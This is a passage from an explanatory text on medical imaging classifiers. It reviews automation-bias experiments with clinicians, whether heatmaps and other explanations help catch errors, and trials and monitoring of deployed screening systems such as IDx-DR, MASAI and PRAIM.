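The rule left far fewer cases for the classifier to decide alone, as it should have. But the error rate among those cases still rose from about 2% to 7%, and clinicians would have had to review nearly nine in ten patients.

### Confidence based on a shortcut

Uncertainty estimates can help verify when to trust an output, but they don't show why the network gave it. Suppose the invented drain detector from the audits gives a pneumothorax score of 95.2% to every patient with a drain and 4.8% to everyone else. If these scores match the true frequencies of pneumothorax in each group of its test set, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though the scores depend only on the drain.

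With conformal prediction and a 10% error rate, the cut-off would usually be 0.048, and every patient would get a list with a single diagnosis. The lists would be correct for 952 of the 1,000 patients, which is better than the guaranteed 90%. They would be wrong for all 40 patients with an untreated pneumothorax, at a stated confidence of 95%. An ensemble of such detectors would give the same wrong answer. A check for unfamiliar images would probably not flag these patients' X-rays either, since 832 of the 1,000 X-rays show no drain.

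Suppose the detector moves to an emergency department where nobody has a drain and 20% of patients have a pneumothorax. It would give every patient a score of 4.8%. Recalibration on local patients would raise all the scores to 20%, and conformal prediction would almost certainly list both diagnoses for every patient. The department would learn that the classifier can't help there, but not that this is because it relies on drains.

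## Experiments on how clinicians use explanations

A heatmap or a list of signs protects a patient only if a clinician acts on it. The usual argument for showing clinicians the basis of a diagnosis is that they will notice when it is bad. For example, if the software reports a pneumothorax because of a chest drain, and the heatmap marks the drain, the clinician should reject the result. Researchers have tested this argument by giving clinicians advice that was sometimes wrong, often on purpose, and counting how often they followed it.

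### Automation bias and how to measure it

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, by following wrong advice or missing what the software did not flag. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Clinicians can also make the opposite error and reject information that the software provides. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

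Four outcomes matter in these experiments: the clinicians' accuracy when the software is right, their accuracy when it is wrong, the time they take, and how much they say they trust it. Many studies report only overall accuracy, which mixes the first two:

overall accuracy = (1 − e) × R + e × W

Here e is the share of cases the software gets wrong, R is the clinicians' accuracy when the software is right, and W is their accuracy when it is wrong. In this invented example, a heatmap makes clinicians follow a classifier more often.

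| | No heatmap | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the classifier is right | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy when the classifier is wrong | 40% | 20% |
| Overall, if the classifier is wrong in 10% of cases | 85% | 87.5% |
| Overall, if the classifier is wrong in 30% of cases | 75% | 72.5% |

At the first hospital, the heatmap raises overall accuracy by 2.5 points even though clinicians catch half as many errors with it. At a hospital where the classifier does worse, the same heatmap lowers accuracy. A display may therefore raise overall accuracy in a study while making clinicians less likely to notice a mistake.

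### How far wrong advice misleads

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. The researchers chose a category to show with each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

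| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They still chose the wrong category more than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong. The system also displayed a heatmap, which the radiologists could switch off. The heatmap didn't prevent the errors, but every radiologist had access to it, so the experiment can't show whether it made errors more or less common.

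Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions either. The radiologists would have made some of the errors anyway, since they chose the wrong category for about a fifth of the mammograms even when the suggestion was right. But a radiologist who ignored the suggestions would have scored about the same in both columns, unless the 12 mammograms were much harder than the rest.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with software marks and once without. Some of the marks were false alarms on harmless variations in the arteries. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without the marks, but only 7 times with them. The figure for moderately experienced readers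 fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The groups were very small, but the scans were the same in both conditions, so harder cases can't explain the change.

Software can also mislead by failing to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these mammograms less closely. Explanations of positive results are little help with this kind of error, because a missed cancer produces no positive result.

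### Whether explanations expose errors

The most direct test of explanations used classifiers with a known shortcut. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the experiment in the medical journal JAMA in 2023 (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each participant saw nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and had to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (The Hospitalist). The software gave predictions for six of the cases (AHRQ, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see a heatmap of the chest X-ray with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

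The clinicians were correct about 73% of the time without a model's help. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without a heatmap and 4.4 points with one.

Jabbour's team had deliberately biased some of the other models. One, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps marked areas of low bone density, which is common in old age and not a sign of pneumonia. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help them regain the lost accuracy.

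These heatmaps marked the shortcut, so an unfaithful map did not cause this failure. To reject the prediction, a clinician had to notice that the map marked bone, connect bone density with age, and conclude that the model was using age instead of signs of infection. Jabbour said clinicians have to understand "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself". The participants were not radiologists, and some may never have seen such a map.

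By these figures, software without heatmaps would do more harm than good if more than roughly 20% of its predictions were biased. At about 20%, the gain of 2.9 points on sound predictions and the loss of 11.3 points on biased ones cancel out.

Specialists may do no better when the marked area resembles disease, judging by how radiologists described false alarms on lung CT scans in the study by Gandomkar and colleagues.

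Another experiment compared two kinds of explanation among 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays and then received advice from an invented AI tool. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. One group saw a box around the area that supposedly supported the advice, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own.

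| | Box | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians correct when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physicians correct when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on the advice | about 19 seconds | about 23 seconds |

Boxes helped physicians when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, and physicians in both groups followed most of the wrong advice. Physicians adopted advice faster when it came with a box, whether it was right or wrong. They showed no sign of spending longer on wrong advice than on right advice.

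Two of the eight X-rays showed a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). When the advice was right, the physicians diagnosed it in 297 of 313 readings (95%). When the advice was pneumonia, they diagnosed the pneumothorax in only 26 of 115 readings (23%). They had opened the X-ray before the advice appeared, so many of them had presumably looked at the collapsed lung and then accepted another diagnosis. Three radiologists had drawn the boxes to fit the advice, so wrong advice also came with a well-made explanation.

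Explanations that name the signs of disease might be easier to check. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a network that looks for signs from a list compiled for dermatologists, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole. It classifies the mole as a melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma signs. The display names the signs and outlines them on the image.

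The team tested the system on 116 clinicians in three phases, first with no help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and the explanation. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| | No help | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Clinicians agreed with the system, all images | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
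| Clinicians agreed with the system when it was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone improved accuracy. Adding explanations raised it by a further 0.9 points, which could be chance. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points with explanations (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9), which could also be chance. Explanations may therefore make no difference to error detection or make it considerably worse, but they are unlikely to improve it substantially. The explanations always came last, so practice may also have contributed to any change between the phases.

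### Trust and satisfaction

Researchers often measure trust because they can do it with just a questionnaire. In the melanoma study, explanations raised the clinicians' trust in the system by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, but barely changed their accuracy. A hospital that had only surveyed its staff would have judged the explanations a success.

Clinicians' trust in the system averaged 7.55 when they agreed with its diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed. Agreement is a reasonable basis for trust if the clinician is usually right. But when she and the system make the same mistake, her trust will also be high, even though this is when she most needs to doubt the diagnosis.

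According to RSNA, Dratsch had suggested that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias. In the last phase of their study, Chanda and colleagues told clinicians whether the system was confident, but this did not solve the problem. Average trust was 6.95 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones.

However, surgeons say they want this information. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons an image from pituitary surgery on which software had supposedly outlined the anatomy, and asked them to rate five kinds of explanation.

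| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Map of how certain the software was in each area | 4.18 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 |
| Score for how closely the image resembled the training images | 3.80 |
| Similar training images | 3.68 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 |

The surgeons ranked saliency maps fourth of the five displays by preference, ahead of similar training images, and did not significantly prefer them to no explanation. One surgeon complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another objected that the map highlighted the obvious boundaries more than the neighbouring areas where surgery is most dangerous.

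These are sensible objections, but the ranking is weak evidence about safety. The researchers made the displays with presentation and drawing software, they used a single still image, and the surgeons made no decisions that could be right or wrong. A surgeon might prefer a certainty map and still follow it when the software gives a wrong answer a high certainty. One participant worried that a certainty of 80% would seem acceptable just because the other structures had scores in the 60s.

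Reviews show that studies of explanations often measure clinicians' trust as the outcome. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (2024) covers seven studies of medical imaging, four of which found that explanations were associated with higher stated trust. In one, 70% of the participating pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust. Whether that increase was desirable depends on how reliable the software was.

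A useful explanation would raise trust when the output is right and lower it when the output is wrong, so average trust might not change. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review that includes ten studies of explanations and clinicians' attitudes, contains some signs of this. Trust rose in four of the studies, fell in three and did not change in three. In two studies, trust fell when the software explained incorrect advice, and the reviewers regard that fall as desirable.

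*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of software that determines how far a cancer has spread, also found that radiologists' trust in an explanation did not always match how well it helped them find errors. In interviews, radiologists put most trust in the explanation closest to their own clinical reasoning. A simpler display that let them check each lesion inspired only basic trust, but it helped them find mistakes about individual lesions. It did not help them judge how the software had combined the lesions into a stage.

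### Why some studies found a benefit

The same 2026 review counted 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. But the imaging studies that compared software with and without an explanation found gains of similar size.

| Readers | Task | Explanation | Accuracy gained by adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians (Jabbour's team) | Respiratory failure, sound model | Heatmap | 1.5 points |
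| 35 neurosurgeons | Brain MRI | Saliency map | 0.8 points, not significant |
| 116 clinicians (Chanda and colleagues) | Melanoma | Named and outlined signs | 0.9 points, not significant |
| 76 dermatologists | Melanoma | Detailed dermatological explanations | 2.8 points, significant |

The neurosurgeons' result comes from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review. Their accuracy on 25 scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the software's prediction, then to 88.5% with the saliency map. The last row comes from *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), in which each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images. A gain of 2.8 points is about half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

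The "positive" and "negative" studies differ by about two points, and chance could account for much of that difference. Explanations added less than five points in all four studies. Where researchers also measured the effect of the prediction alone, it was larger than that of the explanation.

**Expertise.** Explanations should help more if the reader knows enough to check them. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy gained slightly more from explanations (the correlation between experience and gain was 0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy were most accurate when shown the diagnosis without the explanation. In the comparison of boxes with typical examples, physicians who were not radiologists benefited from boxes only when the tool reported high confidence, while radiologists benefited only when it reported low confidence.

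*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how the software affected them. The evidence that experience protects against wrong advice comes from much smaller groups, including the five very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. Experience may well protect against certain errors without predicting the overall effect, but a hospital can't use seniority to decide who needs protection.

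**Type of explanation.** The box did better than the typical example when the advice was right, perhaps because comparing a box with the X-ray takes only a glance. In an experiment with 118 people, counterfactual images did better than two other methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The systematic review on imaging rates this experiment as the most rigorous it covered, but the participants were not experts, so the result is only weak evidence on whether such images help doctors catch mistakes.

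*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues on how the format of a language model's written explanations affects radiologists. Radiologists performed best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed several possible diagnoses, a format doctors use every day.

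**Share of wrong outputs.** If the software is nearly always right, any display that makes clinicians follow it more will raise their accuracy. The advantage of boxes over typical examples came entirely from cases in which the advice was right, which made up three-quarters of the total. A gain in overall accuracy, such as the 2.8 points for the 76 dermatologists, can't by itself show whether the explanation helped them find errors or led them to accept correct diagnoses they would otherwise have rejected. Both effects are useful, but only finding errors would protect patients when the software fails.

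### From experiments to hospitals

In nearly all of these experiments, clinicians read selected cases on a screen, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. These conditions could lead the experiments to exaggerate or understate automation bias.

Participants with nothing at stake may accept suggestions that they would question on a ward. There they could also order a CT scan, ask a colleague or change their minds when a treatment fails, so some wrong diagnoses would do less harm than one would infer from the experiments. Advice invented for an experiment may also be unusually persuasive. In the chest X-ray experiment, the tool supposedly performed as well as experts, and real experts had prepared its explanations.

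Other differences have the opposite effect. Participants know that researchers are studying their decisions, and they usually have more time to think than a radiologist at the end of a long shift. In the mammography study with eye tracking, readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more software marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. A busy department might not allow the extra time.

The software's error rate could raise or lower radiologists' trust in it. In Dratsch's study, radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, then 40 more, nearly a third of which were wrong. In practice, they might stop trusting a product that was wrong that often. But they would probably trust a product more after several hundred correct suggestions in a row than after ten, and its next error would be harder to catch.

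Experiments also contain far more disease than ordinary screening does. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read a set of mammograms in which half showed cancer, compared with 1.6% in the British screening data used to test CoDoC. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the cases has reason to believe a model's false alarm and to doubt its all-clear. In a screening clinic, where almost every patient is healthy, she might dismiss more of the false alarms and overlook more of the cancers the model missed.

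The effect appears in different tasks and at most levels of experience, so the experiments are good evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians. However, they are a poor basis for estimating how many patients it would affect in a particular hospital.

### What a useful test would require

An experiment on whether explanations help clinicians catch errors should use errors the classifier actually made, shown with the explanations its software produced. Invented errors and explanations may differ from real ones. A real network may fail on blurred images or unusual patients, and its heatmap may be far less persuasive than a box drawn by a radiologist. The cases should also include diseases the classifier missed and errors caused by any shortcut that an audit has found.

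Clinicians should record a diagnosis before they see the output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with breast imaging residents, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the software's wrong suggestion, but some residents might have made the same mistake without the software. These invented results for 100 wrong outputs in each group show why the first answer matters.

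| | Output only | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the output | 70 | 70 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 27 | 18 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 2 | 3 |
| Right after seeing the output | 45 | 55 |

When clinicians see only the software's output, they reject 45 of its 100 errors and give a wrong final answer in the other 55 cases. They were already wrong in 28 of those cases, and the software caused the other 27 wrong answers. When they also see the explanation, they reject 55 of the 100 errors, and the software causes 18 wrong answers.

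The test also needs cases in which the classifier is right. An explanation that made clinicians suspicious of every diagnosis would help them reject errors, but they would reject correct diagnoses too. The results should therefore include the rates at which clinicians reject wrong and correct diagnoses, along with the time they take.

Another group of clinicians could see a fake explanation, such as a plausible heatmap from a network with random weights. If they catch as many errors with the fake explanation as others do with the real one, the benefit comes from slowing down or looking again, and a hospital could get it more cheaply with a reminder.

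Such a test needs about 390 readings of wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of rejected errors from 40% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. The comparison of boxes with typical examples had 191 and 238, which helps explain why it could not show whether boxes make errors harder to catch. If each clinician sees two errors, each group needs about 195 clinicians. With ten errors each, 39 would be enough in principle, but repeated readings by the same person carry less information. Clinicians who see ten errors in one sitting may also learn to distrust the software, and the test would then no longer measure what they would do with a product that is usually right.

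## Trials and monitoring of systems in use

Prospective studies follow patients from the moment a clinic takes their images, so they include the blurred photographs and hurried staff that studies of stored images tend to leave out. In some of these studies, only the researchers see the software's output. In others, the output affects which patients have further tests, and these studies come closest to measuring a classifier's effect on patients.

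### A trial of autonomous eye screening

IDx-DR screens retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician reading them. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care practices in the United States. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training. The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software and blocked IDx's access to it until the trial ended.

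The operator took four photographs, and the software reported only whether their quality was good enough. After three failed attempts, she dilated the patient's pupils with eye drops and had three more tries. The software then gave one of two results, "more than mild retinopathy detected" or "not detected", with no heatmap or list of signs. During the trial, this result went to the organisation running the study, so no patient's care depended on it. The trial measured accuracy under clinic conditions, but not whether patients with a positive result would have seen an eye doctor.

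For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a depth scan of the retina, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them. The software detected disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues say these results exceeded their goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. However, the trial's formal tests used lower thresholds of 75% and 77.5%, and the interval is consistent with a true sensitivity a few points below 85%.

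An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the trial's lower sensitivity partly to its stricter reference standard, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and partly to a less selected group of patients. A clinic that relied on the laboratory figure would have expected to miss 3 of every 100 patients with disease, but the trial suggests it would miss about 13.

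The software gave no result for 33 patients because their photographs were too poor, and ten of those patients had the disease. If a clinic refers all such patients, the unadjusted sensitivity is 88.0% and the specificity 86.3%. If it sends them home, sensitivity drops to 83.2%.

IDx-DR resembles a concept bottleneck model. It has separate detectors, most of them convolutional networks, for lesions that eye doctors recognise, such as haemorrhages, and a second algorithm combines their outputs. The trial compared only the final result with the reference standard, so it didn't test whether each detector responds to the lesion it is meant to detect.

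### Google's system in Thai clinics

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that were using Google's retinopathy software. Under the existing system, a nurse assessed each retinal photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in how well they could grade the disease. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, the ophthalmologist's answer could take up to ten weeks. The software was meant to give the nurse a result in about ten minutes.

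Google's software often gave no result. Its developers had designed it to reject photographs below a certain quality, and nurses were photographing dozens of patients as fast as they could, often in poor light. The technology news site Fudzilla reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images.

Rejecting a poor photograph is safer than guessing, but only if someone examines the patient another way. Suppose the software detects 95% of cases in the photographs it accepts, but rejects the photographs of 21% of patients, and none of those patients is examined later. The programme finds 75% of cases (0.95 × 0.79), although the network's measured sensitivity is still 95%.

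The American trial had a similar difficulty at first. Only 64.7% of its patients completed the photographs successfully on the first attempt, and repeat attempts and eye drops raised the share with a result to 96.1%. A clinic with a long queue may not have time for five retries. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a news report on the Thai study, concludes that even a very accurate system can make care worse if its developers haven't adapted it to the clinic.

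In a later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, staff at nine Thai primary care sites received referral recommendations from a deep-learning system on the spot. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, and specificity was about 95% for both. The study excluded patients whose eyes the staff couldn't photograph, so these figures leave out some of the people for whom the earlier system had failed.

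### A randomised trial of mammography screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or to screening supported by Transpara, a commercial product based on a convolutional network. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The software also marked suspicious findings on the image, according to Lund University.

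An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Later results were clearer. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the rest from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

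| | With Transpara | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that a doctor diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers matter because a higher detection rate can be misleading. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman, and finding more of them does not help her. If the extra cancers found at screening were dangerous, interval cancers should eventually become rarer.

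Roughly 82 interval cancers occurred with the software and 93 without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the software if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% rise, just meets that condition. The result is good evidence that replacing many second readings did little or no harm. It doesn't establish that the software prevents interval cancers, because a difference this size could easily be chance.

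The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it came from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) in the Transpara group. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. How much the extra detection helped depends on how many of those cancers were dangerous. Gommers and colleagues did count fewer invasive interval cancers with the software, 75 compared with 89.

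Because the trial tested a whole way of working, its results can't separate the effects of the marks, the scores, and the extra attention a radiologist may give to an examination she knows is high-risk. The trial also used version 1.7 of the software. In a Norwegian comparison, version 2.1 gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. The newer version probably works at least as well, though radiologists would save less time if it also gave more healthy women a score of 10.

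### The German screening programme

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The software came from Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers. It labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious ones, it used a "safety net", an alert that appeared only after the radiologist had read the images and judged them clear. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change her assessment or reject the alert.

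Each radiologist decided, one examination at a time, whether to use Vara's viewer, so women were not assigned to groups at random. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the suspicious examinations in the control group.

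To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated each examination's probability e of being in the AI group, given its readers and whether the software had labelled it normal. They weighted each AI examination by 1 − e and each control examination by e. For example, an examination with a 90% chance of being in the AI group gets a weight of 0.1 if it was in that group and 0.9 if it wasn't. The comparison therefore relies mostly on examinations that had a similar chance of being in either group.

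| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women called back, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The main result is a 17.6% rise in cancers found, from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000. More than half of that rise comes from the statistical adjustment, which also turned a higher call-back rate into a slightly lower one. The adjustment was necessary, and Eisemann and colleagues got similar results from several other methods, but the study is weaker evidence than the Swedish trial because its conclusions depend so much on a statistical model. About 60% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may never become invasive.

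Radiologists using the software saw 2,233 safety-net alerts. They accepted 1,077 and found 204 cancers as a result, though the second reader might have caught some of these anyway. They rejected the other 1,156, and only later diagnoses can show how often they were right to do so.

The "normal" label may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Among examinations that the software classified as normal, they found 25 cancers in 107,164 in the control group and 20 in 154,891 in the AI group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. Automation bias could explain the difference of 16, but so could chance or differences between the groups. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal and 30 seconds on those with no label. Even if the label caused them to miss all 16 cancers, the alerts helped them find many more than that.

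### London's argument from medical practice

None of these studies established why the software flagged a particular image. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine can often do without such knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood, but they had good reason to prescribe both because patients got better. London suggests that people who demand explanations are thinking of experts like structural engineers, who can work out from known laws why a bridge will stand, whereas medicine rarely has that kind of knowledge.

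London adds that plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed this would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. Doctors' judgements about individual patients are often hard to inspect too. London calls a blanket preference for classifiers that are easier to understand a "lethal prejudice". A hospital that chooses a less accurate classifier for this reason will miss disease it could have found.

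By his argument, a high AUC on stored images isn't enough to justify using a system. He would restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have validated it, compare it with ordinary care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that a system's output benefits patients only through what doctors do with it, so a less accurate system that doctors understand might do more good. This is possible, but experiments on clinicians give it little support so far. Explanations raised accuracy by only a few percentage points and rarely helped anyone catch an error.

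The comparison with drugs is a more serious problem for London's argument. A lithium tablet has the same composition in every hospital, and a new scanner doesn't change its effect. Drugs and classifiers are both used on patients who differ from those in the trial, but a classifier's input also depends on the scanner, its settings and how the image is processed. Companies also change the classifier itself. Vara updated its AI models three times during the German study.

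A defender of London can answer that some drugs lose their effect too. When bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, hospitals track the resistance and change prescriptions without waiting for a complete theory. Monitoring could protect patients from a failing classifier in the same way.

I think monitoring outcomes works for detecting changes that affect many images, but much less well for failures confined to a few patients. A hospital might need years of records to notice that a network for detecting pneumothorax misses patients without chest drains. A developer could have predicted this failure before it harmed anyone by erasing the drains from some test images. Knowing the basis of a diagnosis is therefore most useful when mistakes would take longest to notice from patient outcomes.

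### Testing a classifier before relying on it

A local acceptance test checks a finished product on a hospital's recent cases before anyone uses its results. The hospital collects images from its current scanners, pairs each image with a reference standard, and runs the exact version and threshold it intends to use. It counts the images the product rejects as well as the errors. About 200 patients with the disease are enough to detect a serious failure but not a small decline in performance. The cases should include patients on whom a known shortcut would fail, such as people with a collapsed lung but no chest drain.

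The next stage is silent running, in which the software processes new patients' images as they arrive but clinicians don't see its output. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent run of a later version of the Google mammography system that McKinney's team had tested. The software ran on 9,266 examinations at 12 London screening sites, using a threshold its developers had set on older images, mostly from about 2016.

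| Share of women the reader would call back | First service | Second service |
|---|---|---|
| Software, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

After about two weeks the team raised the threshold. They had aimed to keep the software within two percentage points of the human reader but missed by a wide margin at the second service. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the older images, so the problem was mainly the threshold, as it had been for the capsule endoscopy network.

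New equipment was one likely cause of the change in performance. In the team's stored images, the software would have called back 10.9% of women photographed on a newer machine and 6.3% of those photographed on an older model from the same manufacturer. The human readers had also become more selective, and the mix of patients had changed. Gradual change in the images or patients, and the resulting change in performance, is called drift. Because the software ran silently, the drift caused no unnecessary appointments.

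### Monitoring when diagnoses arrive late

Once clinicians start using the output, a hospital can track several signals, and the quickest are the least informative.

| Signal | Available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images rejected | Same day | Errors on accepted images |
| Share of images called positive | Days to weeks | New false alarms that offset new misses |
| Disagreements with clinicians | When the clinician reports | Errors that the clinician repeats |
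| Biopsies and later diagnoses | Weeks to years | Patients diagnosed elsewhere |

Suppose a mammography classifier normally flags 5% of women and the rate rises to 7%. A hospital needs about 1,000 examinations to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and a service that screens 20,000 women a year would do that many in less than three weeks. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%, the hospital needs about 137 cancers. At eight cancers per 1,000 women, it would have to screen about 17,000 women and then wait up to two years or more for the interval cancers to appear. Kelly and colleagues found large swings from one week to the next, so even the rise in the flagging rate would take longer to detect in practice.

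The measured sensitivity of screening software depends heavily on how long researchers follow patients. In Kelly's study of stored mammograms, the software's sensitivity was 91.3% when the reference standard included only cancers found at that screening. With the same software and images, it was 54.1% when the researchers also counted cancers that appeared over the next 39 months. Many of the later cancers may not have been visible on the original mammograms, so the lower figure doesn't mean the software missed nearly half of the visible cancers. But a hospital that never learns about later cancers will measure a sensitivity near the higher figure.

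The same problem arises wherever a negative result ends the investigation. If 100 patients have a disease and the classifier finds 80, the true sensitivity is 80%. If only five of the 20 missed patients return to the same hospital, the sensitivity calculated from its records will be 80 out of 85, or 94%. A hospital can reduce this error by linking its records to a cancer register, or by having experts re-read a random sample of the images that the software classified as negative.

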